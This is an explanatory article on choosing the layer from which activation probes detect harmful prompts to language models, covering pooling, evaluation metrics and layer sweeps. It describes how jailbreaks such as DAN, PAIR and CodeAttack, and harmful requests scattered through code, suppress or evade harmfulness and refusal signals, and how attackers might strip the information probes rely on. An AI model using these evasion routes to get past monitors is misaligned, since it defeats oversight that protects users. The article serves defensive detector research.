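# Choosing which layer to monitor in activation-based detectors of harmful inputs

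## What an activation-based detector reads, and the choice its builder faces

An activation-based detector, also called a probe, is a small classifier that flags harmful requests to a language model by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text of the request. The model already computes these numbers to answer the request, so reusing them adds almost no computation. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every prompt. Anthropic and Google have both built probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work for Claude, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's.

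A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces its own set of activations. Whoever builds a probe must decide which layer's activations the probe will read.

### One prompt on its way through a model

Given the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. Each vector is a list of numbers, with 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 2,048 in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. At this stage, "kill" has the same vector as it would in a question about killing a person.

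The layers then change these vectors, and each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each part reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

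h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention output has been added. So h_ℓ is the original word vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added to it.

A deeper activation has therefore taken in more context. After layer 1, the vector for "process" can contain information from "Python" and "kill", but only from those words' entries in the embedding table. After layer 2, it can also contain what the vector for "Python" took from "kill" in layer 1. Few requests are harmful because of a single word, so the very first layers are probably a poor place for a probe.

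However, information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the vector for "kill" receives nothing from the later words "Python" and "process" at any layer. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote, apparently to free up space. A late layer has had access to more of the prompt, but it may no longer hold the relevant part in a form that a simple classifier can use.

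A 100-token prompt produces 8,000 residual-stream vectors in Llama-3.3-70B, one for each token at each of 80 layers. Most probes read these vectors, but a builder can instead read the output of attention or the MLP before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Evidence that this helps is mixed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports detection scores 7% to 12% higher with these outputs on chemistry prompts in three models, while *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found no significant difference.

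### From a vector to a decision

A linear probe turns one activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its corresponding weight in w, sums the products and adds the constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the total, z, to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to labelled examples while the language model's weights stay fixed.

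Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −0.5. A prompt with activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) gives 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the sigmoid of 1.1 is a score of 0.75. A prompt with activation (0.5, 1.0, 1.5) gives −0.7, for a score of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags neither.

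Real probes need little data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted working probes from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer but leaves open whether the model uses it, though a detector only needs the information to be present.

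### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Both rise as the threshold falls, which makes two detectors hard to compare, so researchers often report AUROC instead. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it doesn't change with the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) recommends it for comparing models.

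That insensitivity is a weakness for a deployed detector, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. If a detector receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false positive rate means it wrongly flags 10,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

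AUROC can be high even when recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% is zero. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 980 score below every harmful prompt. A random harmful prompt then outranks a random harmless one 98% of the time, so AUROC is 0.98. But a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be above the scores of 19 of those 20 harmless prompts, and every harmful prompt falls below it.

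Published detectors show milder versions of the same thing:

- McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations in which a model's output could do substantial real-world harm. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, yet their best probe caught only 43% of such cases at a 1% false positive rate.
- ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's tests and a recall of 30% at 1%.
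- *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.957 alongside 64% recall, with a false positive budget as loose as 5%.

At 0.1% none of these recall figures could be higher, and they would probably be a good deal lower.

The gap matters for choosing a layer because layers often look alike on AUROC. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a probe at the same layer and found similar average AUROCs, 0.975 and 0.982, but recalls of 71% and 80% at a 1% false positive rate. Two layers could easily differ in the same way. One remedy is to report recall at the false positive rate the detector will run at. Another is log-space AUROC, the measure in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which gives more weight to low false positive rates. Both need many harmless prompts, because even with the 750 in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation set, a single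 false alarm adds 0.13 percentage points to the false positive rate.

### Pooling: one score from many tokens

A probe scores each token, but the detector needs one score for the whole prompt, so the builder also picks a pooling rule. Suppose a probe gives the eight tokens of "How do I kill a Python process?" these scores before the sigmoid: −2, −2, −2, +3, −1, −2, −3, −3. The table shows the result under each rule that McKenzie and colleagues compared. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the prompt if the result is above zero.

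| Pooling rule | How it combines the token scores | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Plain average | −1.5 |
| Maximum | Highest score | +3.0 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −3.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens (here, pairs) | +1.0 |
| Softmax | Average in which high scores weigh more (temperature 5) | −0.6 |
| Attention | Average with weights from a second trained vector | Depends on training |

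The maximum rule raises a false alarm because "kill" scores high, and since "kill" comes before "Python", its activation can't reflect what it refers to. Less extreme rules can make similar mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

No pooling rule is best in every case. In their experiments, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and last-token pooling did consistently badly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found the opposite on its data, with an AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, got both results within one model and offer a sensible explanation. Signs of high stakes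 are spread through a conversation, so averaging helped. Their examples of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) differed mainly in the last word or so of the reply, and averaging diluted that difference.

The pooling method also affects which layer to choose. A last-token probe can use only the information that attention has already moved to the final position, and in the first layers that position holds little more than information about its own token, such as a question mark. Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, so it can pick up word-level signals before the model has combined them. On this argument, pooling rules that use all the tokens should work at earlier layers than last-token pooling does.

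The measurements only partly support this argument. Llorente-Saguer selected the best layer separately for last-token pooling and for a form of maximum pooling in four small chat models. In two of them, the selected layer was the same for both. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 7 of 16 for maximum pooling and layer 11 for last-token pooling, as the argument predicts, but the maximum-pooled probe performed about as well at either, with an AUROC of 0.992 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 11. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the order was reversed, with layer 20 of 24 selected for maximum pooling and layer 12 for last-token pooling. The choice mattered more there, since moving the maximum-pooled probe to layer 12 cut its AUROC from 0.982 to 0.929.

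The best layer for one pooling rule can be clearly worse for another, and general reasoning isn't a reliable way to predict whether the best layer will move earlier or later. It therefore makes sense to choose the pooling rule before comparing layers, and to train each probe under the rule it will use. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), fitting a probe on last tokens and then taking its maximum over all tokens was worse than plain last-token reading in every case.

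### Layer numbers and relative depth

A layer number such as 20 means little without the model's total number of layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, Llama-3.1-8B has 32, Gemma-3-27B has 62 and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 20 is at 62.5% relative depth in the 32-layer model and 25% in the 80-layer one, while the 16-layer model has no layer 20. "Early", "middle" and "late" refer roughly to the first, second and last third of a model's layers.

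Converting layer numbers to relative depth can reverse a conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B for their high-stakes probe, and Bajwa and Poesio, training on data from the same set, chose layer 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model's chosen layer is later by number but earlier in relative depth, at 38.75% against 62.5%. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may identify the stakes earlier. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because the two teams selected their layers with different probes and metrics.

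A one-layer difference between papers is best ignored, because some teams read the residual stream before a layer and others after it, and some count layers from zero.

### Reading the prompt alone, or the answer too

An input detector reads only the prompt. It can run during prefill, the pass in which the model processes the whole prompt, so it can block a request before the model starts to answer. A detector that monitors the whole exchange keeps scoring as the model writes.

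Cunningham and colleagues give the main reason to read the answer together with the prompt. Attackers had scattered a harmful question across the functions of innocent-looking code and told the model to piece it together. The prompt looked like ordinary programming, and the harm often became detectable only once the answer began. The researchers compared two defences built from fine-tuned language models rather than probes. One used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The other read the answer with the prompt in view, and testers found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The ratio is rough because two is a small count and the defences guarded different Claude models, but the direction is believable given how the attack works.

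Monitoring the exchange increased that defence's compute by about 50%. A probe avoids most of this increase because the model already computes the activations to produce its answer. But an exchange probe needs a layer that gives usable scores at every token, which is harder than scoring an input, where the probe can use one fixed position at the end of the prompt.

### What the builder trades off

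A builder choosing a layer weighs accuracy, compute, delay and resistance to attack. Accuracy means recall at a false positive rate the service can tolerate. The probe itself needs negligible compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 8,000 operations per token for a mean-pooled probe, against 140 billion for running Llama-3.3-70B as a separate monitor. The depth of the layer determines how much of the main model must run before the probe can produce a score. A probe at layer 20 of 80 can produce one a quarter of the way through the forward pass, and a probe at layer 70 only near the end. An early layer therefore reduces delay, but its accuracy may be low if the model hasn't yet combined the information in the request. Resistance to attack is separate from accuracy on ordinary prompts, because linear probes are known to be sensitive to inputs designed to fool them.

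How much each of these matters depends on what happens when the probe flags an input. If a flag leads directly to a refusal, the probe has to work at a false positive rate of around 0.1%. In a cascade, where a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, the first detector can flag far more inputs. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic onward. A layer that is unsuitable for triggering refusals may therefore work well for the first stage of a cascade.

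## At what depth harmfulness becomes readable

Probes on the first few layers of a language model usually separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. Accuracy rises in later layers, and in the most detailed published curves it comes within a couple of points of its peak between a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. It then often stays nearly flat to the last layer. The depth at which accuracy nears its peak depends heavily on the test prompts, because a probe can score well in early layers by detecting wording or formatting that the harmful prompts happen to share.

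The usual explanation divides the layers into three stages. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which tracks a harmfulness score from layer to layer, gives a common version: early layers represent surface form, such as which words are present; middle layers combine the words into meaning; and late layers extract what matters for the task. The late layers also prepare the output, since the model computes its next token from the last layer's activations.

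If this account is right, probes on early layers should succeed only where harmful prompts use different words from harmless ones, and detecting harm that lies in a prompt's meaning should require the middle layers. Accuracy should fall in the last layers as information about the answer replaces information about the request. The evidence supports the first two predictions reasonably well and the last one only weakly.

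### How accuracy changes from layer to layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer for *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for studying how jailbreaks work inside a model. They used 3,600 prompts for training and 400 for testing, drawn from the part of SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, that applies jailbreak methods to harmful questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Sampling error can't explain the rise, because the standard error on 93% with 400 prompts is about 1.3 points. The paper doesn't give the pooling rule or the layer where accuracy peaked, and it is unclear which prompts served as the harmless class. The result therefore shows that later layers were better, but not which layer is deep enough for a detector.

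Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, give full curves. They also propose a procedure for finding the layer where safe and unsafe prompts are easiest to separate, which they presented at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference:

1. Run 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts through the model and store the activations at every layer.
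2. At each layer, compute the direction w = S⁻¹(m_unsafe − m_safe). Here m_unsafe and m_safe are the average activations of the two classes, and the matrix S measures how much prompts of the same class differ from one another.
3. Project the activations of 100 further prompts, 50 from each class, onto w and compute the AUROC.
4. Choose the layer with the highest AUROC and train the final probe there.

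The method in step 2 is linear discriminant analysis. It gives more weight to numbers that differ between the classes and vary little within them. For example, if two independent numbers in the activation both differ by 2 between the class averages, but the first has a within-class variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, the first gets four times the weight.

To check the procedure, Ermellino and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer and measured its AUROC on the remaining prompts. The layer the procedure chose always came within 0.015 of the best one. This is weaker evidence for the procedure than it seems, because many layers often score close to the best. In Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts about education, every layer from 9 to 28 had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, so almost any layer in the last two-thirds of the model would have come that close.

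The paper doesn't state how it pooled activations across tokens, but its probes were probably applied to the last token's activations. In its generative models, AUROC before the first layer was only 0.52 to 0.65, and an average over all tokens would already have contained information about the prompt's words at that stage.

In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) classified prompts from the activations at the last token. They tested Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, three older chat models with 32 layers each, using prompts from a collection of 94,320, of which 52,000 were harmless. Their classifier was a support vector machine that can learn curved boundaries, so it may pick up information that a linear probe would miss.

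The table compares selected curves from the two studies. The AUROCs come from Ermellino and colleagues. The percentages come from Mia and colleagues and give the share of plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, that the classifier detected. Layer numbers start at 1, and "near its peak" means within 0.02 AUROC or 2 percentage points of the peak.

| Model | Prompts | After layer 1 | First layer near its peak | Peak | After the last layer |
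|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Education policy | 0.91 | 6 of 28 (21%) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Implicit hate speech | 0.60 | 10 of 28 (36%) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Social media policy | 0.63 | 8 of 22 (36%) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Prompt injection | 0.78 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 53% | 15 of 32 (47%) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | HarmBench | 52.5% | 14 of 32 (44%) | 99% | 98.5% |
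| Vicuna-7B | HarmBench | 50% | 20 of 32 (63%) | 93.5% | 88.5% |

All seven curves rise substantially, but they level off at quite different depths, even within one model.

The percentages are less trustworthy than the AUROCs because Mia and colleagues give no false positive rate for each layer. Neither study reports each layer's recall at a low false positive rate, so layers that look equal here may still perform differently in a deployed detector.

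### Wording in the first layers

After layer 1, the model has had almost no chance to combine words into phrases, so a probe that does well at this depth is almost certainly responding to which words or symbols the prompt contains.

On that reasoning, the first two rows of the table are a fairly good test of the usual account. Both rows use the same model and type of probe, but the AUROC after layer 1 is 0.91 on the education prompts and 0.60 on the hate speech. The hate speech comes from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that mostly avoid slurs and other obvious signs. The probe needs more layers when the wording contains few such signs, and its AUROC on the hate speech peaks at layer 13 of 28, close to the middle.

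GUARD-SLM's results on jailbreaks are a more extreme case. For eight of nine attack methods, the classifier detected at least 99.5% of the attacks in all three models after the first layer. At the same depth, it caught only about half of the plain harmful requests. Disguising a request probably doesn't make its harm easier to read, so the classifier may be detecting the disguise instead. Mia and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are visible at every layer and that a defence needn't rely on a particular one.

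The classifier more likely learned to recognise the format of these attacks. Many of them put the request inside a long role-play template, a cipher or a piece of code. The training data included attacks of the same kinds, but its harmless examples were ordinary instructions. Without harmless prompts in the same formats, the 100% figures can't show that the first layer represents harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They trained last-token linear probes at every layer of two models, first on harmful requests and unrelated everyday instructions, and then on XSTest, a set whose harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. "How do I kill a Python process?" is the kind of harmless prompt it contains. The best layer moved a long way:

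- In Qwen2.5-7B, it went from layer 13 of 28 (46%) with unrelated instructions to layer 23 (82%) with look-alikes.
- In Aya-Expanse-8B, it went from layer 3 of 32 (9%) to layer 20 (63%).

Both results fit the idea that wording becomes readable before meaning does. The early peaks are less exact than they look, because the best English AUROC with unrelated instructions was 1.000 in both models, and several layers may have tied at that score. In Aya, layer 3 could just be the first of many equally good layers. The late peaks are more informative because the look-alike prompts remove most of the shortcuts, but the AUROC was still 0.997 or higher, and the dataset had only 450 prompts.

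### What happens in the last third

The predicted drop in detection at late layers is hard to find in several of these models. In Llama-2-7B, detection of plain HarmBench requests reached 99.5% at layer 17 and stayed there through layer 32. In Mistral-7B, it remained between 98% and 99% for the last 15 layers. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the quality of Anthropic's probes stayed high until the final layer.

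Some curves do fall: Vicuna lost 5 points between its peak and its last layer, and TinyLlama lost 0.05 of AUROC on the social media prompts. The ninth attack method in GUARD-SLM, called Jailbroken, also became harder to detect with depth, with detection falling from 97.2% at layer 14 to 90.8% at the last layer in Vicuna, and from 98.7% at layer 15 to 93.4% in Mistral. Testing only plain requests on Mistral would have given no reason to avoid the last layer.

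In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) used only the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token, to train a separate classifier for each of three datasets. They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Dataset | F1 of the final-layer probe | F1 of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier |
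|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 99.1% | Not compared |
| BeaverTails | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 83.5% | 81.9% |

These scores are respectable for a classifier with 12.6 million parameters, but they are little help in choosing a layer, because Khatri and colleagues tested only one. The 99.1% on the first dataset doesn't measure jailbreak detection, despite the dataset's name, because they left out the adversarial prompts. Their classifier was also a neural network with six layers of its own, so it could have recovered information that a linear probe can't. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that harmfulness is linearly separable in the final layer.

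One plausible reason the curves often stay flat is that layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so a signal written in the middle of the model persists unless later layers cancel it or obscure it with larger additions.

The other reason is that if a model is about to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, its preparation for the response also separates the two groups. This is more troubling for a builder because a late probe could stay accurate while detecting the model's coming refusal instead of the harm in the request.

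### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model may refuse a harmless question that looks dangerous, or answer a harmful one after a jailbreak. If the model represented harmfulness and refusal as the same thing, a probe could never catch the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, which are the most important to detect.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole formatted prompt, which includes the special markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. Attention can draw on the full request at both positions.

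In one study, activations from harmful instructions that the model refused formed one reference group, and activations from harmless instructions that it accepted formed another. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction, the activation at the last instruction token lay closer to the refused harmful group, but the activation at the last formatting token lay closer to the accepted harmless group. Harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the last instruction token therefore reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last formatting token reflected whether the model refused it.

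The researchers chose these positions after finding that deleting the formatting tokens that follow the instruction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions affect the model differently. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

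A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to this question, so the refusal direction hadn't produced a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction mostly carries the signal to output refusal words, and left open whether models represent the broader idea of declining. "Refusal" is therefore a slightly too broad name, but the main result still holds, because the two directions pushed the model towards opposite replies.

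The split in this paper is between token positions, so it doesn't show that harmfulness sits in middle layers and refusal in late ones. Zhang and colleagues' case study is a reason not to assume so, because it suggests that signs of the model's response can appear quite early. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful and failed jailbreaks began to diverge in the middle layers, and the expert using the tool identified layer 11 of 32 (34%) as a critical point. All of these prompts were attacks, so the divergence tracked whether the attack worked.

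The riskiest place to put a probe is probably a late layer at the last formatting token, because the model is about to produce the first word of its answer there. In ordinary training data, the model refuses most harmful prompts and accepts most harmless ones, so a probe can reach high accuracy by learning either harmfulness or refusal, and its accuracy on an ordinary test set won't show which one it learned.

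The same doubt applies to Balani and Panda's late peaks. They describe their probe as targeting harmfulness, but they read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, which is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. The best layer for look-alike prompts may come late because meaning takes many layers to compute, or because the decision to refuse becomes clear only in late layers. Repeating the comparison at the last instruction token would help to distinguish these explanations.

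Jailbreaks show why the difference matters. *HARC* (2026), which measured both directions while a model read the prompt, found three patterns:

| Attack | How it works | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to play a character without rules | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the request until it works | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

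A probe that has learned harmfulness can catch some jailbreaks, such as DAN, that a probe that has learned refusal would tend to miss. But it would tend to miss PAIR, and CodeAttack could get past both probes.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness groups to build a detector called Latent Guard, which can do better than a separate safety model. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it classified 75% correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged after they retrained a model to accept harmful instructions.

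A builder who wants to use a late layer should therefore test the probe on harmful prompts that the model answers. If recall drops sharply on those prompts, the probe has probably learned to detect refusal rather than harmfulness, and an earlier layer or the last instruction token is worth trying.

### Two forum posts about where the signal weakens

In a LessWrong post on Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reports that the signal from jailbreaks peaks and then collapses. Each of the 300 prompt sets contained a base prompt, a harmful variant and a harmless paraphrase. At each of the 80 layers, Hoffend measured how much further the harmful variant's activation was from the base prompt's than the paraphrase's was. Hoffend used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

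For standard harmful prompts, the difference grew until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 (83%) and fell by 51%. One reading is that the model recognises the attack and later layers override that recognition. Hoffend also gives three rival explanations:

- Jailbreaks have unusual structures, such as role-play framing and fake system messages, and the model may process these differently whether or not the request is harmful.
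- The model may switch from treating the prompt as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow.
- Jailbreaks may simply be less predictable text, and the late fall may reflect the model resolving its uncertainty.

Hoffend also names the missing control, a set of harmless questions in jailbreak format, such as a baking question that follows a fake system message.

The post's example makes the first explanation plausible. The base prompt and the jailbreak contain the same question about how to break into a car, and the jailbreak only adds a fake system message. The distance between them therefore measures the effect of that message. The 51% fall is a reason to test late layers on jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that a probe on those layers would fail.

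Cappelli, in another LessWrong post, argues against probing the residual stream at all, because a useful signal may be hard to find among everything that earlier layers have written there. Cappelli recommends reading the MLP's output instead, at 40% to 70% relative depth. In the middle layer of Phi-3-Mini, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was 0.39 in the MLP output and 0.06 in the residual stream. Across the six models listed, the separation was 2 to 6.2 times larger in the MLP output.

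The concern is reasonable, but the measurement doesn't test it. Separation here means one minus the cosine similarity of the two class averages, and a large component shared by all prompts can make it tiny without making a probe less accurate. Suppose the average residual-stream activation is (10, 1) for harmful prompts and (10, −1) for harmless ones. The cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, so the separation is 0.02. If the averages in the MLP output are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the similarity is 0 and the separation is 1. The separation is about 50 times larger in the MLP output, but in both cases the classes differ only in the second number, and by the same amount, 2. A linear probe can ignore the first number, so it would do equally well on either, provided that individual prompts vary by the same amount.

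The rest of the evidence is thin too. By default, the script in the post uses eight harmful prompts, such as "How do I make a bomb?", and eight harmless ones, such as "How do I bake a cake?" It reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison with the MLP output. Cappelli has a patent pending, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on language models. The better experiments, which compared detection scores, disagree. The MLP output is worth including in a comparison, but none of this evidence justifies giving up the residual stream.

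### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

Ermellino and colleagues say that they did this, but their experiment tests only the probe. They took unsafe prompts that a probe had caught and shifted the activation x along the probe's own direction:

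x′ = x − α·w/‖w‖

Then they gave x′ back to the same probe. Its new score before the sigmoid is

w·x′ + b = w·x + b − α‖w‖

The score must fall as α grows, whatever the model does with this direction, so a large enough shift will always turn "unsafe" into "safe". A shift in a random direction has little effect, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The model never processed the changed activations, so the result doesn't show the near-total reversal of the model's behaviour that the paper describes.

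When Zhao and colleagues let the model continue from the changed activations, its replies changed. This is evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction, at least when someone asks it about harm.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, an expert used NeuroBreak to examine neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the tool had flagged as important for safety. When the expert switched off those whose output pushed activations away from the probe's harmful direction, in every layer, the model's safety score (one minus the attack success rate) dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, so these neurons had been helping the model resist attacks. Switching off the neurons that pushed towards the harmful direction also lowered the score, to 0.5, although this should have made the model safer. The expert's explanation was that some of these neurons support safety through their effects on later layers. A probe's direction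 is evidently only a rough guide to how the model uses the information.

A detector is at risk under attack if it relies on information that the model doesn't need to produce a harmful answer. An attacker may be able to remove that information from the activations and still get the answer.

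## Running a layer sweep and picking a layer

The depth at which detection levels off varies by model and kind of prompt, so builders have to measure it on their own model and traffic. They usually run a layer sweep, training the same kind of probe at many layers and comparing the results on the same prompts. A sweep quickly rules out the weakest layers but tends to leave several that score about the same, and it is easy to read too much into the small differences between them.

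### The procedure

1. Choose the pooling rule and the type of probe, and keep both the same at every layer.
2. Divide the labelled prompts into a training set for fitting probes, a selection set for comparing layers, and a test set that stays untouched until the layer is final.
3. Run the prompts through the model once and store the activations at 8 to 12 evenly spaced layers.
4. Train several probes at each layer, with different random seeds.
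5. At each layer, find the threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on the harmless prompts in the selection set, and compare the layers' recall at those thresholds.
6. Treat layers whose recall differs by less than the measurement error as tied, and choose among them on other grounds, such as delay.
7. Measure recall and the false positive rate once on the test set, without changing the layer or the threshold.

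Storage is the main practical limit. One activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. Storing activations from eight layers for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 66 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte if the probe uses only the last token. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. Once the probes are trained, the builder can score more harmless prompts as the model processes them and store only the scores.

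Different seeds show how much a layer's score varies by chance. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, the same probe design on the same chemistry prompts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points of log-space AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 points in Qwen3-8B. Logistic regression run to convergence on the same data gives the same weights every time, so for those probes the seed should change which prompts go into the training set.

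Each layer needs its own threshold in step 5 because separately trained probes don't score on a common scale. Recall at one threshold is noisy, which is why the same paper prefers log-space AUROC, calculated over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. A sensible compromise is to use log-space AUROC to discard the weak layers, then compare the rest by recall at the intended false positive rate.

### Why the best of many layers looks better than it is

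A layer's measured score is its true score plus some error. The layer with the highest measured score is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive, so its score will tend to fall on new data. For layers that are equally good in truth, the expected excess is roughly

optimism ≈ c × s × √(1 − ρ)

Here s is the standard error of one layer's score, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at different layers. The factor c grows slowly with the number of layers compared, from about 1.6 for 12 layers to about 2.1 for 32 and 2.4 for 80.

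Suppose 12 layers all have a true recall of 90%, and the builder measures each on 200 harmful prompts, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors were independent across layers, the highest-scoring layer would show a recall of about 93.5% on average. But the layers are all tested on the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard at one layer is usually hard at the next. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 between layers, the average overestimate falls from 3.5 points to about 1.5.

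Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this excess on tasks unrelated to safety. They trained probes on 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models to recover facts about spelling, such as the last letter of a word. They divided the examples into three groups, called folds, that had no words in common. For each fold, they chose the layer by its accuracy on the other two and recorded that layer's accuracy on the remaining fold. Reporting the best layer's accuracy instead would have given results 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

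That effect is small, and it didn't grow with model depth. Changing the random seed had a larger effect, with standard deviations of up to 0.042 in a preliminary check on five models. But these figures are for accuracy with about 800 examples per task. Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% is much noisier, so the excess in a safety sweep could well be larger than 0.019.

The method also has a small leak, which Acharya and colleagues acknowledge. Call the folds A, B and C, and suppose A is the one held out for testing. The layer's score on B comes from a probe trained on A and C, so A has already influenced the choice of layer. Fully nested selection removes the leak:

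1. Set A aside.
2. At every layer, train on B and score on C, then train on C and score on B.
3. Choose the layer with the best average.
4. Train a new probe at that layer on B and C together, and score it on A.
5. Repeat with B and then C set aside.

Nested selection is worth using when labelled prompts are scarce, but a separate test set serves the same purpose more simply when there are plenty.

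### The PRISM probe

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a looser method for PRISM, a linear probe that screens instructions to household robots. Some of these instructions are openly dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain", while others use harmless words but are dangerous in practice, such as "microwave an egg". The researchers trained a last-token probe at every layer on 600 tasks, with five-fold cross-validation, and chose the layer with the highest accuracy.

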